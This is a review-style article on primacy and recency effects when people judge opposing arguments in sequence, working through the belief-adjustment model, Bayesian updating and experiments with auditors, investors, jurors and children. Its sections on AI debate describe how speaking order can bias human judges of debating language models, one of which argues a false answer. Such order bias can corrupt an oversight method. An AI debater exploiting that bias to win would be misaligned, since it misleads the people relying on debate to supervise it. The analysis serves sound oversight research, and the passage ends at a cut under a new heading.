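# Primacy and recency effects when people judge sequential opposing arguments

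## What an order effect is and how it is measured

An order effect is a difference in judgment caused only by the order in which people receive the same material. When two sides argue in turn, a primacy effect favours the side heard first, and a recency effect favours the side heard last. The person judging may be a juror, a voter, a debating adjudicator or a reader of two opposing articles.

After the Second World War, Carl Hovland and colleagues at Yale began to test what makes a message persuasive, and in 1957 they published *The Order of Presentation in Persuasion*. According to the encyclopedia entry *Primacy/Recency Effects*, many studies found an advantage for the first speaker, others found one for the last, and some found no effect. Some of this disagreement reflects how people judge arguments, but some may arise because studies measured different things under the same name, so the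 terms need careful definition.

### One case in both orders

Suppose a tenant (side A) and a landlord (side B) dispute who should pay for a flooded kitchen, and each writes one statement. A hundred people read the tenant's statement first and the landlord's second, and another hundred read them in the reverse order. The tenant wins 55% of verdicts when the tenant's statement comes first and 45% when it comes last.

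The order difference is a side's win rate when it speaks last minus its win rate when it speaks first. Here it is 45 − 55 = −10 percentage points. A negative difference means primacy and a positive one means recency. The landlord also wins 45% when speaking last and 55% when speaking first, so the landlord's difference is −10 too. The two sides' differences always match when there are only two possible verdicts, so one number describes the case. Whoever speaks first wins 55% of the time, five points above an even split, and the order difference is twice that margin in size. A study that reports the first speaker's win rate can therefore seem to disagree with one that reports the order difference, even when the effect is the same.

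Suppose the tenant's case were stronger, so that the tenant won 70% of the time when speaking first and 60% when speaking last. The order difference would still be −10 points, but the tenant would average 65% over the two orders. The 15 points above 50% are a side effect, which is an advantage that comes from the position defended, regardless of speaking order.

Counterbalancing means showing the same case in both orders to different judges, which separates the effect of order from the effect of content. The judges usually have to be different people because someone who has already decided a case cannot come to it fresh. Some laboratory studies use the same participants repeatedly. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) combined both designs and found a recency effect when the items of evidence conflicted.

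Each case has to be counterbalanced, meaning that it is shown in both orders. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read an argument between two language models about a detective story. One model accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Readers chose correctly 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Among readers whose written reasons the researchers analysed, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the two stories where the correct side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the two where it spoke second. Because each of the four stories ran in only one order, the gap could be a large primacy effect, or the second pair of stories could have been harder.

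Even a fully counterbalanced experiment measures only the net effect of order. *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) reviews experiments in which people see a sequence of signals and estimate a probability. In several, the earliest signals counted for more than those in the middle, and in several others, the latest signals did. Benjamin notes that reversing a sequence shows only whether primacy or recency dominates. A difference of zero between the two orders could therefore mean that order has no influence or that the two effects cancel out.

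### First word, last word, side and burden of proof

Speaking first, having the last word, defending a particular side, and bearing the burden of proof often occur together. The party with the burden of proof must establish its claim, and it loses if the judge remains undecided. In a hearing with one speech each, the second speaker has the last word, but in longer exchanges one party may have both the first word and the last. *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (Stetson University, 2022) revisits a 1968 article by the legal scholar Lawson, who worried that the prosecution in criminal trials had both the first opening and the final closing words. The prosecution also always defends the same side and bears the burden of proof, so a conviction rate alone cannot show which of these four factors produced it.

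One side of a debate can have an advantage that does not depend on the order of the arguments. In *Pro Arguments, Con Arguments and Status Quo Bias*, Spiegler analyses a model of debates over several issues in which arguments against an option affect the outcome more than arguments for one, and the status quo has an advantage. In any format where the same side always opens, the results would combine an advantage of this kind with any order effect.

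The table shows a hypothetical format of this kind, in which Side A always speaks first, always bears the burden of proof, and wins 40% of verdicts. Four explanations fit that result.

| What is at work | A first (observed) | A last | Order difference | A first, burden moved to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges favour the side heard last | 40% | 60% | +20 | 40% |
| A's position is harder to defend | 40% | 40% | 0 | 40% |
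| The burden of proof costs A verdicts | 40% | 40% | 0 | 60% |
| A's position is very weak, but judges favour the side heard first | 40% | 20% | −20 | 40% |

The observed column has the same value in every row, but the true order difference ranges from +20 to −20. In the last row, the opening side loses most of its cases even though opening helps it. Win rates from debating tournaments in which one side always opens are ambiguous in the same way.

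Isolating the effect of having the last word is harder still. If the speeches run A, B, A, reversing them to B, A, B changes both who opens and who closes, so the comparison measures the two effects together. An experimenter could compare A, B with A, B, A, but the extra speech means the material also differs.

### The Bayesian benchmark

How far should order matter to a judge who reasons well? For one kind of evidence the answer is exact. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, then gives:

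*odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of A's evidence × likelihood ratio of B's evidence*

Suppose the judge starts at even odds on the tenant's claim. The tenant has a plumber's report with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the landlord has a photograph with a likelihood ratio of 1/2. If the tenant goes first, the odds go from 1 to 3 to 1.5. If the landlord goes first, they go from 1 to 0.5 to 1.5. Both orders leave the tenant's claim at 60%. Benjamin shows that the result is also the same whether the judge revises after each item or considers all the evidence at once. By this standard, step-by-step judgment (an opinion revised after every speech) and end-of-sequence judgment (one opinion after hearing everything) should agree.

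The result holds only if the items are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one doesn't help us predict the other, and if each item has a fixed strength. Other rules easily break the second condition. MYCIN, an early computer program for medical diagnosis, scored evidence with "certainty factors". *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (2013) works through the original definition, under which favourable evidence closes a set share of the gap between the current belief and certainty, while unfavourable evidence removes a set share of the belief. For example, belief might start at 0.40, with a favourable item of strength 0.7 and an unfavourable one of 0.5. With the favourable item first, belief rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41, leaving the claim slightly doubtful. With the unfavourable item first, belief falls to 0.20 and then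 rises to 0.76, leaving the claim fairly likely.

A judge can show a recency effect by treating each speech as a new statement of how probable the claim now is. Jeffrey's rule, a method for updating beliefs on uncertain evidence, works this way, and *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) gives an example in which the second item overwrites the first. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (2021) shows how primacy can arise when a person begins with several possible starting beliefs and discards those that fit the first evidence badly. Some of the discarded beliefs would have fit the later evidence well, but the person no longer considers them, so the early inference continues to affect the person's judgment. Psychologists' best-known account of order effects, Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model of 1992, allows for both primacy and recency,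 as *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes.

People come closer to the benchmark than one might expect, at least with simple evidence. In *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, Sarnoff (2025) gave participants four signals about a hidden state and asked for a probability after each. Some sequences had three signals that agreed and one that conflicted, and Sarnoff varied the position of the conflicting signal. Order affected the answers of only a quarter to a third of participants, but their belief in the better-supported state was between 25 and 57 points lower when the conflicting signal came last. An average order difference of ten points across a group may therefore mean that order shifts everyone's judgment slightly, or that it doesn't affect most people but changes the verdict of a minority.

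### When order matters without any error

According to *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008), the order of two pieces of information does not affect the result of Bayesian updating in the special case where neither revises the other or makes it obsolete. Draws of coloured balls meet this condition, but opposing speeches may not, because a rebuttal tries to revise the earlier argument or make it obsolete.

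*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives a simple example in which two debaters advise someone on a holiday. The first proposes Alaska and the second proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A sensible listener changes their mind at each step, so stopping the debate one turn earlier would change the verdict. The last speaker gains because nobody has yet answered the last point, not because the listener is biased.

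The first speaker has a different advantage, which is choosing what to argue about. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) study a listener who weighs five points equally and wants to side with whichever of two debaters is favored by at least three of them. There is time for only two arguments. If one debater makes both, the best rule for deciding the winner still errs in 4 of the 32 possible situations. If the two debaters speak simultaneously, the best rule makes the equivalent of 5 errors, and if one speaks and the other replies, it makes 3. Taking turns therefore helps the listener, but only under a rule in which the force of a reply depends on the argument it answers. Under the rule they construct, for example, only an argument on the second point counts as a reply to an argument on the first. The first speaker's choice of topic therefore also determines which replies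 will work.

People seem to treat an argument's position as information. Glazer and Rubinstein told students that an opponent had shown education declining in Bangkok, and that they could reply with evidence of improvement in one of four other capitals. Half of 38 students chose Manila, the nearest. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. One explanation is that citing a distant city sounds like admitting that the neighbouring one has declined too. The classroom samples were small, and the researchers call for more experiments. *Inferring the importance of arguments* also supports the idea that position carries information. It proposes that listeners expect speakers to put arguments in a certain order, and give extra weight to arguments that appear where they expect the important ones.

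An experimenter who swaps the order of two fixed texts measures the effect of order alone, but the texts must make sense in either position, which rules out real rebuttals. If the sides instead argue live in both orders, they can rebut each other, but their arguments then differ between the orders, so the measured difference also includes the effect of how each side used its position. That difference may be more useful to someone designing a procedure, but it is no longer evidence that judges are biased.

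Judging between two sides also differs from remembering a list. People recall the first and last items of a list better than those in the middle, which psychologists call the serial-position effect. The reference entry *Serial position effect* warns against confusing this with order effects in general. Someone can remember the landlord's closing speech almost word for word and still find for the tenant. According to *Primacy/Recency Effects*, persuasion research found that memory by itself was a weak predictor of which side convinced people.

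### AI debate

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a human or another model judges which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed it for training AI systems on questions too complicated for a person to judge unaided. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one, but treated this as something to test. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the debaters argue for three rounds before a judge picks the winner. When the judge is a language model, researchers also have to check for prompt position bias, a preference for an option because of where the prompt lists it, regardless of when its side spoke. If a question has a known answer, they can measure how much speaking order affects the judge's accuracy. But debate is meant for questions without known answers. Running such a debate in both orders can reveal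 that the verdict depends on the order, which means one of the two verdicts is wrong, but it can't show which one. A system trained on these verdicts learns partly from the order in which the debaters spoke.

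## The belief-adjustment model and its tests

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, decision researchers at the University of Chicago, set out to explain why some experiments find primacy and others recency. Their 1992 paper, *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, gives an equation for how people revise an opinion after each item of evidence. In this model, whether primacy or recency occurs depends on when people have to answer, how complex the evidence is and how many items there are. Earlier versions of the theory had circulated since 1985, so some of the tests are older than the paper.

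Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000), in *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, describe two alternatives to the model. One was that people forget early evidence, which would produce recency, but here too what people remembered only weakly predicted what they believed. The other was that people pay less attention to each successive item, which would produce primacy, but this theory did not explain why attention declines.

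### The equation

The model treats a belief as a number between 0 (the claim is certainly false) and 1 (it is certainly true). Each new item changes the belief as follows:

S_k = S_(k−1) + w_k [s(x_k) − R]

S_k is the belief after item number k, and S_(k−1) is the belief before it, which Hogarth and Einhorn call the anchor. S_0 is the belief before any evidence. The item is x_k, and s(x_k) is the value a person gives it, which may differ between people hearing the same speech. R is the reference point with which the person compares the item. The weight w_k, between 0 and 1, determines how much that comparison changes the belief.

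People can encode evidence in two ways. In evaluation mode, they judge whether an item supports or undermines the claim, so s(x_k) runs from −1 to +1 and R is 0. In estimation mode, they treat the item as an estimate of how strongly they should believe the claim, so s(x_k) runs from 0 to 1 and R is their current belief. Suppose a judge who is 90% sure of a claim hears evidence that suggests 70%. In evaluation mode, the evidence is favourable and raises the belief a little. In estimation mode, it lowers the belief because 70% is less than 90%.

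The size of the weight follows what Hogarth and Einhorn call a contrast effect:

w_k = α S_(k−1) if the item is negative, meaning that s(x_k) is at or below R

w_k = β (1 − S_(k−1)) if the item is positive, meaning that s(x_k) is above R

The constants α and β, each between 0 and 1, measure a person's sensitivity to negative and positive evidence, respectively. The weight on negative evidence grows with the current belief, and the weight on positive evidence grows with the distance between that belief and certainty. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues explain in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same contrary information therefore has more impact on someone with a stronger belief.

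Wang and colleagues object that α and β stand for individual differences that nobody has identified. The equation describes what a sensitive person does, but doesn't explain why some people are more sensitive than others.

### Two opposing arguments in both orders

Suppose a judge starts at 0.5, uses evaluation mode and has full sensitivity (α = β = 1). The judge hears one argument for the claim, with strength +0.6, and one against it, with strength −0.6.

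| Order | After the first argument | After the second argument |
|---|---|---|
| For, then against | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80 | 0.80 − 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.32 |
| Against, then for | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.68 |

The two arguments are equally strong, but the first moves the judge's belief by 0.30 and the second moves it by 0.48, so the judge ends up leaning towards whichever side spoke last. The second argument has a larger effect because the first has already pushed the belief towards one end of the scale, which leaves more room to push it back.

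The gap of 0.36 between the two orders is the product of the two strengths, 0.6 × 0.6. To see why, write p for the strength of the favourable argument and n for the strength of the unfavourable one, ignoring its minus sign. The final beliefs are:

For, then against: S_0 (1 − p)(1 − n) + p(1 − n)

Against, then for: S_0 (1 − p)(1 − n) + p

Both lines contain the same term in S_0, so subtracting one from the other leaves pn. The starting belief affects the judge's final belief but not the gap between the orders. A judge who began at 0.9 would finish at about 0.38 or 0.74, depending on the order, again a gap of 0.36. With less than full sensitivity, the gap becomes αβpn.

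According to this result, order should matter most when both sides argue well. Two arguments of strength 0.2 leave a gap of only 0.04, while two of strength 0.9 leave a gap of 0.81. However, if the judge decides for the claim whenever the belief is above 0.5, order changes the verdict only when the two final beliefs fall on opposite sides of 0.5, which may not happen in a one-sided case.

MYCIN's original certainty factors follow the same arithmetic, which is why the two orders in that example ended 0.35 apart, or 0.7 × 0.5.

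If both arguments are favourable, the model predicts no order effect in evaluation mode. Each argument closes a fixed share of the remaining distance to certainty, so the final belief is the same in either order.

An experiment with 315 physicians, which *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) recounts, allows a rough check of the contrast rule. The physicians estimated the probability that a woman had an infection, starting from her complaint alone and then revising twice. Their average estimates were:

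| Order | Complaint only | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination, then laboratory tests | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Laboratory tests, then history and examination | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.59 |

The laboratory tests lowered the average by 23 points when they came first and by 27 when they came second. These drops are almost the same share of the belief just before the tests, 34% and 35%, as the contrast rule requires. The history and examination fit the rule less well, closing 33% of the distance to certainty when they came first but only 27% when they came second. If they had closed 33% both times, the two orders would have ended about 11 points apart instead of 8. Bayes' theorem, applied to the change each kind of evidence produced when it came first, gives 0.58 in either order. The contrast rule therefore describes the averages fairly well, although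 individual physicians may have reasoned in other ways.

Models other than the contrast rule can also produce such a pattern. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* uses a theory in which people look at each kind of evidence from a different point of view, and changing the point of view disturbs the earlier judgment. The theory borrows its mathematics from quantum physics but makes no claim about the physics of the brain. In an experiment, 291 people judged the probability of guilt before any evidence, after one side's case and again after the other's. The researchers varied both the order and the strength of the cases. The quantum model fitted the results better than two earlier models of order effects that each had the same number of parameters.

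### One judgment at the end

The equation so far describes step-by-step judgment. For end-of-sequence judgment, Hogarth and Einhorn use a different version:

S_k = S_0 + w_k [s(x_1, …, x_k) − R]

Here s(x_1, …, x_k) is one combined value for the whole set of evidence. If arguments of +0.6 and −0.6 combine to 0, the belief stays at 0.5 in either order. The contrast effect does not occur because the judge never forms the intermediate belief of 0.80 or 0.20.

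Primacy can arise when a person with no prior opinion forms an initial one, the anchor, from the first item and then combines the later items into a single adjustment. This gives the first item disproportionate weight. Hogarth and Einhorn expected this effect with short, simple material.

For complex material, however, they expected people to revise their opinion as they go, even when nobody has asked them to, because combining many details at the end puts a heavy load on memory. The final answer should then show the same recency as step-by-step judgment. Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, reports a broader view from social psychology, that people mostly form opinions while information is arriving and work from memory mainly when a question takes them by surprise. A juror or a debate judge knows the question from the start, and so may form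 an opinion early even when asked for only one verdict at the end.

People can also weigh all the evidence together even when they report a belief after each item. The step-by-step equation assumes that the current belief carries forward everything that matters from the earlier evidence. Sarnoff tested this assumption in the experiment with four signals and found violations. According to the data, these occurred because some participants processed the signals in aggregate.

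### Long series and the full set of predictions

The length of the series matters because people may tire or stop attending closely as it goes on, which reduces their sensitivity to new arguments (α and β). In the example above, suppose that the judge has full sensitivity to the first argument and only half to the second. With the favourable argument first, belief rises to 0.80 and then falls to 0.56. With the unfavourable argument first, it falls to 0.20 and then rises to 0.44. In both orders the judge ends up leaning towards the side that spoke first, which is a primacy effect. Primacy occurs in this example when sensitivity to the second argument is below 62.5% of its original level. Above that level, the contrast effect outweighs the decline in sensitivity and the result is recency.

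These pieces give the following predictions for mixed evidence, where some items favour the claim and others oppose it.

| Material | Length of series | Step-by-step judgment | End-of-sequence judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Short | Recency | Primacy |
| Complex | Short | Recency | Recency |
| Simple | Long | Push towards primacy | Push towards primacy |
| Complex | Long | Push towards primacy | Push towards primacy |

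In *Examining the Effects of Presentation Patterns, Orders, and Information Types*, Almilia, Hartono and colleagues (2013) say a short series has at most 12 items. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado describe simple material as single items in a reasonably familiar task, and complex material as material that contains a lot of information or is unfamiliar. A hearing with one substantial speech from each side is short and complex, so the model predicts recency whether the judge answers after each speech or only at the end. The prediction is less clear for a debate of several rounds, because the series is longer.

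Some of the table's predictions are easier to test than others. A "push" towards primacy might reverse a recency effect or only reduce it, so an experiment that finds recency in a long series does not refute the model outright. The distinction between simple and complex material is also loose, so researchers can call the material complex if they find recency in end-of-sequence judgments and simple if they find primacy. Step-by-step judgment of a short series avoids this problem because the table predicts recency for both kinds of material.

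### Auditors, investors and tax advisers

Much of the testing comes from accounting, where professionals receive good and bad news about a company in an order that often has no meaning. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) applied the model to auditing and noted that it predicts no order effect when all the evidence points the same way. According to Almilia and colleagues, the early auditor experiments agreed with this prediction, showing recency with mixed evidence but not with consistent evidence. They also report that Krishnamoorthy and colleagues compared four theories in 1999, including a version of Bayesian inference, and found that only the belief-adjustment model captured both the direction and the size of auditors' revisions.

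Almilia and colleagues ran their own test with 43 accounting and management students and practitioners. The participants valued shares in a fictitious company, starting from a price of 1,900 rupiah. Some received good news and then bad, and others the reverse. Those who revised the price after each item showed recency, as predicted. This gives the prediction some support, but the four groups had only 10 to 12 people each, too few to estimate the size of the effect with much precision.

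In *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) ran three experiments in which a total of 120 MBA students valued an asset from a detailed scenario. Mixed information produced recency in both step-by-step and end-of-sequence judgments, and consistent information produced no order effect. Both results fit the table if the detailed scenario counts as complex.

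Another failed prediction, from the 1985 version of the theory, was that consistent information should change people's beliefs more when it arrives all at once than when it arrives piece by piece. Ibrahim and Shehata found no significant difference. In a 2007 experiment that Almilia and colleagues describe, the accounting researcher Robert Pinsker found that, contrary to the prediction, good news about a company raised investors' valuations more when it arrived piece by piece.

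*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* reported the results that conflict most with the 1992 theory. As predicted, recency grew when two conflicting items were further apart in value. But when the researchers compared the same people across conditions, the distance between the items was the main influence on the size of the effect, even when both items pointed the same way. The theory predicts that two favourable items will produce no order effect in evaluation mode, however far apart they are.

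An averaging rule would produce this result. Schlottmann uses such a rule, which comes from the psychologist Norman Anderson and which has the same form as the estimation equation. Each new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the value of the latest item:

new belief = (1 − w) × old belief + w × value of the new item

If w is the same for both items, the gap between the two orders is w² times the difference between their values. With w at 0.5, the gap is 0.075 for items with values of 0.9 and 0.6, and also for items with values of 0.7 and 0.4, which lie on opposite sides of 0.5. The participants may therefore have been averaging in a task that counts as evaluation under the theory. This would also help explain why other researchers found no order effect for consistent evidence. Items on the same side tend to be close together in value, so averaging produces a gap too slight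 for a small experiment to detect.

Researchers have tested for recency when money is at stake. El-Gazzar, Saleh and Ibrahim (2018), in *An Examination of Order Effects on Investors' Judgments in an Emerging Market*, describe a 1997 study by Tuttle and colleagues in which participants traded shares in laboratory markets. The traders received identical information in different orders, and prices showed significant recency. El-Gazzar and colleagues ran three seven-trader markets in Egypt and reported primacy. In the market that received two items of bad news followed by two of good, the average price fell from 126.75 to 124.63. In the market that received the good news first, it rose from 119.53 to 126.50. A third market received good and bad news together and finished at 124.21.

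This is weak evidence against the model. The markets began at different prices before any news arrived and finished within about two units of each other, so most of the apparent primacy comes from the difference in starting prices. With only one market for each order, an order effect can't be distinguished from the habits of a particular group of seven traders.

Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts (1992), in *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, asked tax professionals to judge ambiguous tax treatments, varying the order of the information and the client's preference. The order affected the beliefs of experienced professionals, but the client's preference did not. Inexperienced professionals showed the reverse pattern. Experience seems to have protected professionals from only one of these irrelevant influences. These results complicate the belief-adjustment model, whose equation has no term for experience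 or client preference.

Kahle, Pinsker and Pennington (2005), in *Belief Revision in Accounting*, reviewed tests of the model in auditing, tax and financial accounting and found some mixed results. They pointed out that most studies examined only one influence at a time. This is a serious gap because the model's main predictions concern combinations of response mode, complexity and length.

### Tests with long series

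The model's prediction for long series has fared poorly in tests. Pinsker (2011) gave people long runs of good and bad company news in three experiments, two with undergraduates and one with nonprofessional investors. According to El-Gazzar and colleagues, one experiment used ten good and ten bad items and another used twenty of each, both well over the 12-item limit for a short series. Pinsker found recency in every condition of all three experiments. In the 40-item experiments, the effect was significantly larger when people received the news one item at a time than when they received it all together.

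According to the theory, attention declines over a long series, so recency should weaken as the series gets longer. But El-Gazzar and colleagues describe the evidence for recency as weak with 20 items and strong with 40. Pinsker suggests that investors' attention doesn't fade because they actively look for information. If so, the equation may correctly describe what happens when sensitivity falls, but sensitivity may not fall simply because a series is long.

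Order effects may depend on time as well as on the length of the series. El-Gazzar and colleagues describe a 2015 market experiment by Daigle, Pinsker and Pitre in which a long series of news first produced primacy and later recency. A single measurement of prices could therefore have shown either effect, depending on its timing.

Studies of how people judge cause and effect have also found both recency and primacy. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* reviews an experiment in which people judged how closely a symptom went with a disease. They rated the connection stronger when the block of cases showing it came last. In another experiment, people judged whether a plant's colour went with the region it came from, and early evidence of a connection had more influence. Both tasks present a series of cases rather than two arguments, and the length of the series alone does not explain why their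 results differ.

### Practice and feedback

Recency can fade with practice. Wang and colleagues asked 140 students to act as the commander of a naval ship and decide whether an approaching aircraft was friendly or hostile. The students learned, in turn, whether the aircraft was on a commercial route and whether it had replied to a warning. They gave a probability from 0 to 100 before learning either fact and again after each one. In the training trials, they could then find out what the aircraft really was.

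Before training, the students' final belief that the aircraft was friendly averaged 41.9 when the favourable fact came first and 50.8 when it came last, a recency effect of about nine points. The effect was still present after the first block of 36 training trials but had disappeared after the third. Students also changed their belief less after each fact as training went on, although this reduction was not statistically significant in the group that saw mostly hostile aircraft.

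The training showed students how often aircraft with mixed evidence were friendly. In the group that saw equal numbers of friendly and hostile aircraft, aircraft with one favourable and one unfavourable fact were friendly exactly half the time, whichever fact was favourable. Students who had learned this from repeated cases had less reason to react strongly to the second fact.

Wang and colleagues reproduced the decline with UEcho, a computer model in which beliefs and evidence form a network and each belief gains support from others that fit with it. They made the network less sensitive to new evidence as it gained experience, partly by lowering the belief-adjustment model's α and β. The network's order gap was 53 points before training, about six times the students' gap, and between 0.8 and 2.5 points afterwards. The simulation supports the idea that falling sensitivity can remove recency,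 but it does not reproduce the size of the effect in people without experience.

Other training has not eliminated recency. In *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, it remained after participants were trained to understand the task and assess the evidence. The difference may lie in feedback. The students in the naval task could check their answers on case after case, while instruction alone doesn't let people discover that they react too strongly to the latest item. Tax professionals have years of experience, but they may rarely learn whether they judged an ambiguous treatment correctly. Most people who judge arguments may also get little feedback. Jurors, for example, usually decide one case and never find out whether they were right.

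### Confidence as a source of primacy

The belief-adjustment equation has no term for how sure people are of their own estimate. Suppose two judges in the flooded-kitchen dispute both put the tenant's claim at 70%, but one has read a single complaint from the tenant and the other has read a thick file. If their sensitivities are equal, the equation predicts that the landlord's reply will move both estimates by the same amount. It seems more natural to expect the judge who has read the file to move less.

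Morton (1993), in *Order effects in auditors' internal control judgments*, built a rival account on this idea. Morton proposed that belief perseverance, the tendency to hold on to a belief despite contrary evidence, grows with confidence while the contrast effect shrinks. The latest evidence therefore has more influence when confidence is low, which produces recency, and the first impression is harder to correct when confidence is high, which produces primacy. In Hogarth and Einhorn's equation, a successful opening speech raises belief and so makes it more vulnerable to the reply, but in Morton's account the speech can also make the judge confident enough to resist the reply.

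Morton tested this with 50 auditing students and 85 experienced auditors from two large accounting firms. They read about a hypothetical client's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch errors in its accounts. Half the items described strengths and half described weaknesses, with either the strengths or the weaknesses first. Some participants received a short series and others a long one. Morton used their stated confidence to predict how the order effects would differ between groups.

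The predictions held for the students but not for the auditors. Any order effects in the experienced groups were recency effects. This is a problem for the theory, because Morton varied experience as one of two ways to change confidence. Professional experience may make people more willing to revise a first impression, even when it makes them surer of their judgment.

Wang and colleagues also think that confidence reduces the influence of the latest evidence, but they expect the order effect to disappear rather than turn into primacy because, in their account, a confident person reacts to each item in proportion to its real value. Their naval experiment fits this prediction, but it involved only recency, and they left open whether their model could explain primacy.

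*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* (2014) presents a mathematical model of a person who hears two opinions in turn and prefers views close to their own, a preference psychologists call confirmation bias. The model predicts recency, so listeners can be reluctant to accept opposing views and still end up closer to the last one they heard. The paper notes that researchers often link confirmation bias to primacy, but primacy appears only in an extreme version of the model, where an opinion can backfire and push the listener the other way.

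### Response mode in a legal case

Comparing results across studies cannot settle whether response mode matters, because the studies also differ in their material and participants. Qiao and Lagnado (2025) varied response mode and order within the same criminal case, loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose murder convictions the Court of Appeal overturned in 2003. The 159 participants read four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, with one side's set before the other's. One group judged the probability of guilt after every item, and the other only after each complete set.

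Participants who answered after every item gave an average final probability of guilt of 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last. Their verdicts also depended on the order. Order made no significant difference to the probabilities or verdicts given by participants who answered after each set. A direct test confirmed that the effect of order on the probability ratings depended on when participants answered.

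Hogarth and Einhorn predicted the recency in step-by-step judgment, but not the absence of an order effect in the other group. The case contained much unfamiliar information, so it should count as complex, and the model predicts recency for complex material in both response modes. The group that showed no order effect even gave an opinion halfway through, which should have supplied the intermediate belief that the contrast effect needs. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that these participants may have built a coherent story from all the evidence, but also acknowledge that the case may not have been complex enough to overload memory.

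In a second experiment, Qiao and Lagnado analysed the answers of 93 people, who judged the first side's evidence item by item and then the second side's as a whole. The average probability of guilt was 60.7% with the prosecution last and 55.4% with the defence last, a difference that was not statistically significant. They conclude that recency arises when people process the latest evidence item by item. The sample leaves room for doubt, because the reported test result is compatible with anything from a primacy effect of about 4 points to a recency effect of about 15, close to the 19 points in the first experiment.

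The participants also stated how likely each item of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent. Qiao and Lagnado used these answers to calculate what each person should believe under Bayes' theorem. In step-by-step judgment, people's beliefs did not differ significantly from the calculated values at any stage. But if the strength of the evidence is fixed, Bayes' theorem gives the same answer in either order. Unless the groups started from different beliefs, participants must have rated the same evidence as stronger or weaker depending on when they saw it. The order effect may therefore come from how people assess each argument rather than from how they combine it with their existing beliefs.

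Schlottmann found the same difference between response modes in 80 children aged about six or nine. The children saw four cards, one at a time, and judged how good a story character had been over a year or how much treasure lay hidden in a city. When they answered after each card, the latest card strongly influenced their judgments, especially among the younger children. When they answered once at the end, there was no recency. If young children forgot the early cards, the single final answers should have shown recency too.

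The children's final answers also showed no primacy, which the model predicts for short, simple material. Judging only once, at the end, weakened or removed recency in both the legal case and the card task, but it did not produce primacy. Asking judges for a running score after every speech may therefore create part of the recorded order effect.

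## What theory predicts for debates with several alternating turns

The worked examples so far gave each side one speech, but in many debates the sides alternate for several rounds. Hogarth and Einhorn predicted that length pushes judgment towards primacy, assuming that attention fades. If attention stays constant, their equation gives a different result. The calculations below extend the equation to alternating speeches. They depend on the 1992 paper's assumptions but are not results from it.

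### Equal arguments in every round

Take the same judge as before, who starts at 0.5, has full sensitivity and revises after every speech. Every favourable argument has strength p and every unfavourable one has strength c, ignoring its minus sign. The letter n now stands for the number of rounds. A full round multiplies the belief the judge brought into it by a = (1 − p)(1 − c). It then adds p(1 − c) if the favourable side opened, or p if that side closed. Repeating this n times and subtracting one order from the other gives:

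*last speaker's advantage = pc (1 − aⁿ) / (1 − a)*

This is the order difference measured in belief instead of verdicts. When both strengths are 0.6, a is 0.16, and the judge's final belief in the claim is as follows.

| Rounds | For opens, against closes | Against opens, for closes | Last speaker's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.360 |
| 2 | 0.291 | 0.709 | 0.418 |
| 3 | 0.287 | 0.713 | 0.427 |
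| Unlimited | 0.286 | 0.714 | 0.429 |

Extra rounds of equal strength do not reduce the advantage. Each new round shrinks the advantage from earlier rounds to 16% of its size, then adds 0.36. With weaker arguments, the advantage starts smaller but grows more, because each speech erases less of the effect of earlier speeches. At a strength of 0.2, it rises from 0.04 after one round to 0.08 after three, and approaches 0.11 with more rounds.

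If the judge starts at 0.5, extra rounds don't change who wins. Suppose the stronger side's arguments all have strength 0.6. If the weaker side's arguments are above 0.375, whoever speaks last wins. Below that level, the stronger side wins in both orders.

In the example, the judge's belief keeps swinging between about 0.29 and 0.71. Irving and colleagues treat such swings as a sign that debate is not working, because by the final statement further argument should no longer change the judge's mind. They suggest asking for the judge's opinion at different points to see whether it settles. But Qiao and Lagnado's criminal case suggests that frequent questions can produce recency. Stopping the debate at different points for different judges would avoid this problem.

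A different theory also predicts that the advantage grows. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* describes people who give their earlier belief too little weight when new evidence arrives. Suppose a judge keeps only 80% of the earlier belief's log odds at each speech, and the argument then multiplies or divides the odds by 4. The first speech again moves belief from 0.5 to 0.80. The last speaker's advantage is then 0.14 after one round, 0.22 after two and 0.28 after three. A judge who keeps all of the earlier belief returns to 0.5 after every round, whichever side speaks first.

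### When later arguments are weaker

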